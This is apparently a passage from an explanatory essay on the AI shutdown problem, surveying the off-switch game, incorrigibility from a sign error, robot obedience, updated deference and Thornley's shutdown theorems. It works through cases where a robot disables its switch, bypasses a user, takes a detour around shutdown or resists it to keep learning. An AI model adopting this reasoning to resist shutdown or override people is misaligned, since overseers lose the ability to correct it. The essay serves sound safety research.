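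Deferring to a lottery can at best tie with the robot's best alternative. They tie if E[U] is exactly 0, or if the lottery is certain to pick what the robot would have picked anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare these ties to the results of Soares and colleagues, whose utility-indifferent agent was at best neutral about its switch. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the earlier model differs because it contains no human whose behavior could reveal more about the utility function, and that indifference is the solution when there is nothing left to learn.

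### When the robot is certain

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U. Such a robot has nothing to learn from the human, so deferring to her is among its best options only if she makes the right decision every time. The formula for Δ shows why:

- If U is positive, Δ = −U·(1 − π(U)). This is 0 if she is sure to let the robot go ahead, and negative otherwise.
- If U is negative, Δ = U·π(U). This is 0 if she is sure to switch it off, and negative otherwise.

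(The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round. As printed, Δ could never be negative and the corollary would be false.)

Suppose Rob knows that the hotel is worth exactly 10 to Alice, and that she rejects good hotels by mistake one time in twenty. Asking her is worth 9.5 and booking outright is worth 10, so Rob books without asking. If she never made mistakes, Rob would be indifferent between the two.

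The chess robot and the coffee robot have fixed objectives, so in this game they are certain of U and gain nothing from human oversight. Even a small chance of a mistaken press then gives them a reason to disable the switch. A machine can be in this position even if its objective is correct. Rob bypasses Alice here for her benefit, and she is better off if its estimate of 10 is right. The danger is that a robot that is wrongly certain of U would also bypass her.

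### A human who makes mistakes

People aren't perfectly rational, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. She follows a *logistic* choice rule:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and when β is very large, she chooses almost at random. With β at 10, she approves a hotel worth 10 to her about 73 percent of the time and one worth 40 about 98 percent of the time. She wrongly approves a hotel worth −10 about 27 percent of the time.

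Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer to somebody who makes mistakes, if the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution:

Δ = σ²·E[dπ/dU] − |μ|·Pr(C)

The symbols mean the following:

- μ is the average of the robot's belief, its best guess at U, and |μ| is the size of that guess without its sign.
- σ is the standard deviation of the belief, so σ² measures how uncertain the robot is.
- dπ/dU is how quickly the probability of approval rises as the action gets better for the human. E[dπ/dU] is its average over the robot's belief.
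- C is the event that the human corrects the robot, which means that she overrules its best guess. If μ is positive, she corrects it by switching it off. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting it go ahead. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction.

The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[dπ/dU], whose left side is the value of deferring. Subtracting the value of the best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 if it is negative, turns the first term on the right into −|μ|·Pr(C) in both cases.

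The robot would expect to lose |μ|·Pr(C) if corrections came at random, like the lottery's. It gains σ²·E[dπ/dU] because the human's corrections depend on what the action is worth to her. This gain is large if the robot is uncertain and that dependence is strong. If she is, on average, less likely to approve better actions, the gain is negative and the robot should never defer to her.

With the logistic rule, E[dπ/dU] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. This expectation is small when β is large, because a very erratic human's choices reveal little about U. It is also small when she almost always makes the same choice, because the robot learns little from a choice it could have predicted.

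The table shows four cases in which the robot's best guess is 10. When σ is 30, the robot's belief is close to Rob's original one.

| Robot | Human | σ²·E[dπ/dU] | \|μ\|·Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain (σ = 30) | Rational (β = 0) | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Uncertain (σ = 30) | Somewhat noisy (β = 10) | 9.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Confident (σ = 5) | Rational (β = 0) | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Confident (σ = 5) | Nearly random (β = 100) | 0.06 | 4.75 | −4.7 |

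An uncertain robot still has good reason to defer to somebody who makes occasional mistakes. The last row corresponds to an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows quite well that it should drive there safely. Its driving could be faulty, but a toddler could hardly tell, and would be about as likely to press a big red button for no reason as for a good one. The researchers consider it irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch at all.

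This can happen with adults as well as small children. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that an adult who suddenly has to take over a self-driving car may do worse than the car's best guess, because the adult needs time to work out what is going on. In the model, the adult's β would be high for those first moments.

If Δ is negative, then instead of deferring, the robot acts at once if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. If μ is exactly 0, acting and switching off have the same expected value, so deferring is optimal however erratic the human is, provided she follows the logistic rule.

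A robot that is uncertain enough can still defer to a human who makes mistakes. If the car's best guess were still 10, σ would have to be about 45 instead of 5 for it to defer to the toddler. Hadfield-Menell concludes in his slides that as people become less rational, the robot has to be more uncertain to keep deferring to them.

His slides also include a human who makes consistent mistakes because she has the wrong idea of what she wants. Suppose Alice rejects every hotel worth less than 20 to her, when she should reject only those worth less than 0. With Rob's original range of −40 to 60, she approves 40 percent of hotels, worth 40 on average, so deferring is worth 16, which is 6 more than booking. The advantage disappears only when her cutoff reaches 40. Rob can therefore gain from deferring to a badly biased user, as long as her answers still separate good hotels from bad ones.

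### How much doubt designers should build in

If more uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer, as in Theorem 2, designers could seemingly make the robot safer just by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of doing this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has never met. From market research, she knows how U varies across customers, and she expects each customer to give the robot a rough indication of their own U. She can tell the robot to treat this indication as less reliable than it is, which keeps σ high. The researchers calculated the robot's incentive to defer and the average utility that customers got from the robot. As σ rose, the incentive kept growing, but the average utility peaked when σ matched the uncertainty that the evidence justified.

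In the toddler example, a designer could cause the loss by setting the car's σ at 50 without changing its best guess. The car would then offer the child the button, but the child would be no better at judging its driving. If a σ of 5 was correct, each trip would be worth about 5.3 instead of 10, because the child would stop the car on nearly half the trips.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots with one, four and eight possible actions, and found that the same gain in the incentive to defer reduced utility more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

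A longer list of hotels shows why. Suppose one hotel is worth 40 to Alice and every other hotel is worth −10. Alice gives a hint that points to the right one 90 percent of the time. If Rob follows the hint and then asks for her approval, the result is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 on average. If the designer has made Rob so doubtful that it ignores the hint, it proposes a hotel at random, which is worth an average of 10 with four hotels on the list and only 5 with eight. Alice can veto the bad hotels, but her veto doesn't help Rob find the good one.

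Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Adding uncertainty is therefore not a simple way to make machines safer. If an accurate estimate leaves Δ near 0, as it does for the confident robot with a rational user, designers can make the robot more willing to defer only by making it less useful or by making people's decisions more reliable.

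Designers also have to estimate β. If they overestimate people's rationality, the robot will defer more often, but it will sometimes hand the decision to somebody who makes things worse. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell tried to recall whether it was better to overestimate or underestimate rationality and concluded that the answer was not simple.

### Two answers to two questions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when the best policy permits shutdown, and they called their result complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's, which is about when shutdown doesn't disrupt learning.

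The two results also make opposite assumptions about the reward function. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers wrote it correctly, so the agent should learn nothing from an interruption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that nobody can write it correctly, so when a human presses the off switch, the robot gets valuable evidence about what the function should have been.

The warehouse robot shows when each assumption helps. The safely interruptible learner keeps trying its short cut through the crowd, whereas the uncertain robot in the off-switch game would take a press as a sign that the short cut is bad for people. In the rain, the safely interruptible learner does better, because the uncertain robot could wrongly conclude that nobody wants the boxes unless it also understands that rain was the reason for the press.

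## Where the off-switch argument can fail

The uncertain warehouse robot would misunderstand the person who pressed the switch if it took a press in the rain to mean that nobody wants the boxes. Theorem 1 of the off-switch game rules out this mistake by assuming that the robot values information and interprets the human's response correctly. It also assumes that the human chooses well and can see everything relevant to the choice, that the robot's beliefs about her preferences are sound, and that the robot has no other way to learn them. Violating some of these assumptions weakens the argument much more than violating others.

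### A robot that would rather not know

Good's theorem about free information covers only agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that advanced machines will meet either condition.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an alternative to expected utility in which an agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight smaller than the chance of doing at least that well, such as the square of that chance.

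Suppose Rob, the assistant that books hotels for Alice, is 90 percent sure that a hotel is worth 10 to her and otherwise expects it to be worth −10. If he asks her, he receives the wrong answer 15 percent of the time. Rob is cautious, so he weights each improvement over the worst outcome by the square of its probability. He therefore values booking without asking at −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2. If he asks and hears "no", the chance that the hotel is good falls to 61 percent, which is too low for him to book. Asking thus has three possible results: a bad booking (1.5 percent), no booking (22 percent) and a good booking (76.5 percent). He values that prospect at −10 + 0.985² × 10 + 0.765² × 10, or about 5.6, so he books without asking, because a false "no" might stop him from booking a good hotel. A Rob who maximizes expected utility would book even after a "no", so asking could do him no harm.

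Agents that avoid options with unclear odds can also refuse free information. Neth suggests that designers might still want such agents, because many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and would like their assistants to be the same.

The other condition, correct updating, is hard to meet because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Real machines will at best approximate it, and a sensible machine would allow for sometimes updating wrongly. It could then have reason to avoid information, like an investor who stops checking prices because he overreacts to bad news. Neth points out that if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, however small, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

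None of this affects the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first set it up. If Alice always chooses well, deferring is at least as good as booking or doing nothing, whatever U turns out to be. Buchak's theory also favours an option that is never worse and sometimes better. Rob's skill at updating doesn't matter either if Alice's "no" cuts his power instead of advising him. Neth accepts in a footnote that when her answer takes effect automatically, the remaining reason not to defer is that the answer may be misleading. My example also needed an answer that was wrong 15 percent of the time. Information aversion is therefore a weak objection unless the human's answers are unreliable.

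### Misheard answers

Rob might mishear Alice over a bad connection. Engineers can fix that, but she might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. Neth models all of these as a probability e that her answer is the opposite of her real preference.

He returns to the confident Rob whose range is −10 to 90, and for whom booking outright is worth 40. If this Rob asks, there are two ways he can end up booking:

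- Alice likes the hotel (90 percent, worth 45 on average) and the answer is right. This contributes 0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) = 40.5 − 40.5e.
- Alice dislikes the hotel (10 percent, worth −5 on average) and the answer is wrong. This contributes 0.1 × (−5) × e = −0.5e.

Asking is therefore worth 40.5 − 41e, which falls below 40 once e exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. The same calculation for Rob's original range of −40 to 60 gives a much higher limit, and a calculation for a still more confident Rob gives a much lower one:

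| Rob's range for U | Booking outright | Asking | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01e | 0.01% |

In each row, the limit is the incentive to defer when answers are perfect, divided by the average absolute value of U. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, Rob won't ask if he is confident enough.

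Errors like these can also make it better for Rob to listen to Alice than to let her decide. With e at 2 percent, deferring is worth 39.68, while booking outright is worth 40. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is also worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. So Rob still has no reason to avoid her opinion, but he has a reason to keep her from enforcing it. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

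Neth's 1.2 percent limit depends on mistakes being equally likely whatever is at stake. That assumption is reasonable for a bad connection, but people seldom confuse a hotel they would love with one they would hate. Suppose instead that Alice follows the logistic rule from the off-switch game with β = 5, so that she errs mostly when little is at stake. By my calculation, she then makes the wrong choice in about 6 percent of cases, five times that limit, but asking her is still worth slightly more than booking without asking (40.2 against 40).

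A second reply is that Rob *should* book without asking if he has good reason to think that a "no" would probably be a mistake. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable, but only if Rob's initial beliefs, his *prior*, are reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want. If Rob's deference depends on his prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

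Neth illustrates the danger with Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. A confident Rob, aware that he might misread people's wishes, carries out the plan without asking. But high stakes alone don't make Rob skip asking. Suppose he gives a plan a 99 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −1,000. If he misreads the answer with probability e, asking is worth 9.9 − 19.9e. His best alternative, doing nothing, is worth 0, so he would ask even if he misread the answer 49 percent of the time. He skips asking only if his prior gives too little weight to the possibility that people would hate an orange sky.

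### People who choose badly

Alice may also convey her decision perfectly but decide badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a formula for this case, but it assumed a normally distributed belief and one particular kind of human error, described by a logistic rule. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) sought a result for any belief and any pattern of mistakes.

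They treated the human as a perfectly rational player whose utility function is random. With some probability she has her real utility function, and otherwise she has its exact opposite and rationally picks the worse option. This sounds odd, but since she has only two options, picking the wrong one is the same as picking the worst one. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers:

- p⁺, the probability that the action is good for her (p⁻ = 1 − p⁺ is the probability that it is bad)
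- r⁺ and r⁻, the probabilities that she chooses correctly when it is good and when it is bad
- e⁺ and e⁻, the average value of U when it is good and when it is bad

Deferring is worth p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻. (The printed theorem has r⁻ where 1 − r⁻ belongs, but the proof has the correct term.) Acting is better than deferring if p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ is positive. The first term is the value she loses by stopping good actions, and the second, which is negative, is the harm she prevents by stopping bad ones. Neth's numbers again give a limit of 1.2 percent.

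A confident robot is more likely to bypass a human who rejects good options than one who approves bad ones. In Neth's example, suppose Alice never rejects a good hotel but approves half of the bad ones. Asking her is worth 40.5 − 0.25 = 40.25, so Rob asks. If she rejects every bad hotel but also 2 percent of the good ones, asking is worth 39.7, and Rob books without her. Designers who want such a robot to leave its switch alone therefore gain more by preventing accidental presses, say with a cover over the button, than by training people to spot more of the robot's errors. But a person who spots few errors will get little protection from the switch.

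The five-number formula multiplies r⁺ by e⁺, which is correct only if Alice is as likely to misjudge an excellent action as a barely acceptable one. For the logistic Alice with β at 5, the formula puts the value of asking at 38.8, but the true value is 40.2. If Rob relied on the formula, he would wrongly bypass her.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found it counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimizes her own utility, and pointed out that the robot in that model never learns what she likes. In their version, the person first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. She may choose at random between options she can hardly tell apart. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons and then decides whether to cook a new recipe, ask her first,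 or do nothing. They again found that the robot must be uncertain about her utility to leave its off-switch alone.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order in every round and can follow it or do something else. The robot treats each order as evidence about what the person values. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that sometimes disobeys will serve her better than one that always obeys, provided its model of her is correct.

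The reason is that a robot can learn a person's preferences from many orders together. If Alice has asked for a quiet room on nineteen trips and a room above a nightclub on the twentieth, Rob may serve her better by questioning or ignoring the last request. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person was more erratic, the robot took longer to learn from her but eventually gained more by disobeying.

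This is a good argument for letting a robot override a slip of the tongue, but it makes no exception for an order to shut down. The robot would weigh that order against everything else it believes about the person, and could override it for the same reasons.

### What the human cannot see

So far, Alice has known what the action is worth to her, even when she chose badly. But a capable machine may know things about its plans that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational and gives both players the same goals, but lets each see only part of the situation.

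In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that is equally likely to be "legacy" code, written for version 1.0, or "modern" code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which it is. The payoff for running the code is the same for both of them, and not running it gives 0:

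| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running code:

1. On version 1.0, the user faces an even chance of 3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses.
2. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she agrees.
3. Half the time they get 0, and half the time they get 2 on average. Always asking is worth 1.

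Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code:

1. If the code is legacy, it runs on either version, for an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1.
2. If the code is modern, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5.
3. Each kind of code comes up half the time, so this plan is worth 1.75.

Garber and colleagues show that the second plan is the only optimal one. Although the assistant shares the user's goals and she chooses rationally given what she can see, it still bypasses her whenever it has legacy code. This includes cases on version 2.0, where she would have refused if she had known.

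The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She would then refuse exactly when the code doesn't match her system, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than either plan above. In general, Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer.

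Between these extremes, giving the human *more* information can make the assistant defer less. Consider a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit, the assistant's best plan is always to ask. If she can see the whole number, its best plan is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking and ask only about the other, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3. She can then infer from a request which kind of code the assistant has, and use the extra digit to block only the worst combination of code and version. If the assistant asked every time, she couldn't tell which kind of code it had.

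Limited communication between the human and the assistant can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one additional message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. In some of their examples, the assistant defers less to a better-informed human even if she infers nothing from being asked.

Bypassing the user can be a problem even if the assistant does so only when this serves her better on average according to its payoffs. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about, such as having a say. The payoffs may also be wrong. If the designers had entered 3 where the true loss was 30, the user could not stop the legacy code, because the assistant's plan never lets her see it first. A practical system can reduce this risk by explaining its proposals fully, but that becomes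 harder the more its knowledge exceeds what a person can take in.

### Errors in the robot's own beliefs

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the model behind the off-switch game, to examine what happens when programmers make a mistake. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The two values are equally likely, and the robot doesn't know which is correct. In one robot out of ten, a sign error in the code turns the −50 into +54.

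The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In half of these cases the true result is −50. That loss occurs 5 percent of the time overall and lowers the average result by 2.5. The remaining cases can add at most 1.45 to the average, so nobody should switch such a robot on.

Carey then added an off switch that the human can use after the robot has set out on the risky course but before it does any damage. The faulty robot ignores the switch. The robot is uncertain about U, as it should be according to the off-switch game, but only between 2 and 54. Because of the sign error, it rules out a negative U, so it expects to gain nothing from a human veto and to lose something if people sometimes press the switch by mistake.

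Designers could instead build in a rule that the robot must shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This gives a value of 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can order a shutdown, the faulty robot takes that route and the expected loss returns.

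Carey tried to remove the motive for the detour by changing the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes robots without the fault shut themselves down too, so they become useless. With utility-indifference-style compensation, the robot stays on the direct route if the detour is slightly worse for it, but takes the detour if it is slightly better, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts. Making the robot obey the human whenever it is indifferent doesn't help much, because it would be indifferent at every point where she could shut it down and so would make no decisions of its own there.

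Milli and colleagues found that a robot's model of a person's preferences can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Suppose a robot scores actions on two features and models a person's preferences as a weighted sum of the two. It can move forward, which scores (1, 1), stand still, which scores (0, 0), or move back, which scores (−1, −1). Moving forward is best if the weights add up to more than 0, and moving back is best if they add up to less than 0, so no weights make standing still better than both. If the person orders the robot to stand still because a child is in the way, and the model has no feature for children, the robot can only treat her order as a mistake.

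In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, while robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more. This suggests that designers who want to err on the side of obedience can partly remedy the problem by giving the robot a model with more features than it seems to need. Milli and colleagues also proposed treating an early inclination to disobey as a warning sign. A robot that estimates preferences in a certain simple way should almost always obey the first order it receives if its model is right. If it is inclined to disobey from the start, its model may be missing something, and it should obey.

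Carey considers remedies of this kind incomplete, because a system that can detect one type of error may still resist correction when it has another. A wrong prior or a wrong discount rate for future rewards could cause the same problem. To cover every case, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason exactly over all possible worlds and values. Designers would need shortcuts, and an off switch is there partly in case those shortcuts contain errors. Carey would prefer a system that shuts down as long as one small, carefully checked part works. I think this is the most damaging objection to the off-switch game as a safety measure, because the robot's reason to accept correction depends on the same beliefs that may need correcting.

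### A robot that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, Rob can find out what Alice wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model. A robot with other sources of information may do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

If Rob's range is the original −40 to 60 and 5 percent of Alice's decisions are mistakes, deferring is worth 18 − 26 × 0.05 = 16.7. If Rob could learn the exact value of the hotel by studying her past trips, deciding for himself would be worth 18. He would then disable the switch if studying the trips and disabling it together lowered his payoff by less than 1.3.

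An objection associated with Yudkowsky extends this to the long run. The entry *updated deference* considers an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one and believes that humans know. Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose there are three equally likely candidates. The AI achieves 10 if it optimizes the right one and 0 if it optimizes a wrong one, while humans, who are less capable but know what they want, achieve 6 on their own. The AI's options are:

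- Act now on its best guess, which is worth 10/3, or about 3.3.
- Let the humans shut it down and carry on without it, which is worth 6.
- Stay on, watch the humans until it knows which candidate is right, and then optimize that one, which is worth almost 10.

As in the off-switch game, an uncertain AI does better by being shut down than by acting at once. But it does better still by learning more before acting, and it can't learn once it is off. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning, while it is still uncertain.

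The argument matters mainly when none of the AI's candidate utility functions is right, because the AI then cannot end up with the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language explanation of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre, gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Asking people would settle the colour without making the AI doubt the paperclips. Similarly, Soares and colleagues' drug-dispensing agent wanted to know only which drug worked better.

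Making the AI believe that it can't learn from human behavior which candidate goal is right might keep it uncertain forever, but it would also remove the AI's reason to defer, because the AI would learn nothing from the humans' attempt to shut it down. Some uncertainty may also remain without any such design. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is best for a person under two different goals, a robot that sees her take it can remain unsure which goal she has, even if she is almost perfectly rational. For example, if the action is the only good one under her real goal and one of two equally good ones under the other, a robot that began by thinking the two goals equally likely would become only two-thirds sure of the real one. This remaining uncertainty doesn't preserve the incentive to defer, however, because a robot that expects to learn nothing more can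 treat the average of the remaining possibilities as its fixed goal.

The entry suggests that the AI would need an unusual kind of doubt, in which it expects its conclusions to be wrong even after taking all the evidence into account, including the evidence that people are trying to switch it off. But an agent ordinarily revises its beliefs when it sees new evidence and then trusts the revised beliefs.

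The best reply is that a robot *should* defer less as it learns more about what people want. A new assistant should check most decisions with Alice, but one that has worked for her for twenty years needn't ask whether she wants a quiet room. Milli and colleagues support this reply mathematically. As their robot learned, the only orders it stopped obeying were those that were bad for the person who gave them. On this view, an agent fails people if it knows what they want and still lets them make a terrible mistake.

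That reply assumes that the robot becomes more accurate as it becomes more confident. The proof holds only if the robot's prior gives some probability to the person's real preferences and the robot has a correct model of how her orders depend on them. Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong in places, so they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now and decide for themselves when to obey only in the long term.

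According to *updated deference*, designers who could write down a prior that reliably led to people's real values would already have solved most of the alignment problem and would have little need for an off switch. Until they can, they need the switch most for a robot that has learned the wrong values. But that robot will also defer less over time, because it grows confident in the same way as a robot that has learned the right ones. An operator who sees a robot overrule an order can't tell from that alone whether it has learned the right values.

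## Later formal statements of the shutdown problem

Operators who can't tell whether a robot has learned the right values would like it to shut down on request in either case. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, turned this wish into three conditions. The agent must:

1. shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

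Neither 2016 result guarantees all three conditions. A safely interruptible robot has no reason to keep its switch working, and the robot in the off-switch game bypasses people once it is confident enough. The third condition rules out machines that are safe only because they can do very little.

Most of the later proposals change the agent's goals, whereas Orseau and Armstrong changed what an agent learns and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed its assumptions about people.

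### Why a preference for staying on is enough

Thornley's first theorem is about an agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent has three options: leave the button alone, with a 50 percent chance of a press; try to prevent a press, with a 10 percent chance; or try to cause one, with a 90 percent chance. Call the agent's prospects without a press *On* and its prospects after a press *Off*. Each is a lottery, meaning a set of possible futures with their probabilities.

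In the restatement by Thorstad, the theorem has six assumptions:

1. *Menu-independence*: which of two options the agent prefers doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. *Monotonicity*: a higher chance of the preferred lottery is better.
4. *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: moving probability between two lotteries that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
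5. *Backward induction*: the agent predicts what it would do and get at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
6. *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: the agent cares about what its interference leads to, but not about having interfered.

Now suppose the agent prefers On to Off. The argument goes as follows:

1. By backward induction, the agent sees that each of its actions leads to On or Off, and that the actions differ in how likely each one is.
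2. On after interfering is a slightly different history from On after leaving the button alone. By the sixth assumption the agent ranks the two equally, and by the second and fourth it can substitute one for the other.
3. By monotonicity, a 90 percent chance of On is better than a 50 percent chance, which is better than a 10 percent chance.
4. By menu-independence, this ranking still holds when all three actions are available. So the agent tries to prevent the press.

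If the agent prefers Off to On, the same steps show that it will cause a button press. The proof doesn't require a numerical reward or a wish to survive. The conclusion doesn't apply to a safely interruptible agent, which violates the fifth assumption because its predictions leave out interruptions.

An agent with no preference between On and Off would have no reason to cause or prevent shutdown. But Thornley's further theorems suggest that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will seldom lack such a preference. If the coffee robot ranks On and Off exactly equally, one extra cup of coffee in On would make it prefer On. Utility indifference is designed to keep the agent exactly indifferent by recalculating its compensation after every step.

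### What a request tells the agent

In this model, nobody asks the agent to shut down before it acts. Thorstad adds a shutdown request and compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, so it can change what the agent prefers.

For example, Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, expects a booking to be worth 10 to Alice before he hears from her, so he prefers On to Off. If she is rational and asks him to stop, a booking is worth −20 on average, so he prefers Off. All six assumptions still hold, but the theorem now predicts that Rob will press the button himself. As in the off-switch game, which Thorstad cites, the request changes the agent's preference by changing its beliefs. Thorstad also drops the requirement not to cause shutdown requests, because he doesn't assume that an agent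 should avoid encouraging shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

His second point is that an agent that cares about respecting people may not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent would violate the sixth assumption once someone made a request.

Both points depend on an agent that cares what people want. A machine that cares only about paperclips mainly learns from a request that someone is more likely to press the button. Thorstad accepts this, but replies that someone has to argue that an agent would be so indifferent. An agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

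He is right that the theorem doesn't establish which preferences real systems will have. But designers install a switch partly in case an agent's preferences or beliefs are wrong. Carey's robot with the sign error was built to serve people and was uncertain about their wishes, yet it ignored an order to shut down because it had ruled out that its plan could be harmful. An agent with this kind of fault can't correctly interpret a request to shut down.

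Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about what agents learn. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training determines an agent's goals only in situations it has visited, and that every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to a state that it could keep revisiting. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, swapping the rewards of those two states turns any reward function that favors shutdown into one that favors staying on. When there are many states it could keep revisiting, only a small minority of the reward functions favor shutdown. Thorstad answers that training carries over to new cases, and that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

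### Preferences only between lives of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to avoid the conclusions of these theorems by dropping their shared assumption that the agent's preferences are *complete*. Roughly, preferences are complete if, whenever the agent has no preference between two options, slightly improving either one creates a preference.

People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Assigning each flavor a utility number can't represent these preferences, because pistachio's number would have to equal two different numbers, one for each kind of mint.

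Thornley wants agents to have gaps of this kind between lives of different lengths. His condition is *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is one possible course of the agent's life until shutdown:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end after the same number of steps.
- It has no preference between any two that end after different numbers of steps, however much better one of them becomes.

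"Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

An agent that chooses at random between short and long lives might seem likely to choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses a length directly. Whatever it does, each length keeps some probability, so it is choosing between lotteries. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on making early shutdown less likely:

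| | Paperclips if life lasts one step | Paperclips if life lasts two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. An agent that satisfies POST compares the options one length at a time, and allowing shutdown is better in both columns. The general argument has four steps:

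1. The agent doesn't care which length it gets.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to make one outcome likelier than another if it has no preference between them. Someone happy with any flavor of ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one.
3. So the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. Thornley calls this *neutrality*.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. So it doesn't resist.

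This proposal constrains the agent's preferences in only one respect. It allows almost any preferences between lives of the same length, including a preference for more paperclips. Thornley therefore offers it as a third line of defence, in case designers fail to align an agent fully and also fail to train it to be averse to resisting shutdown.

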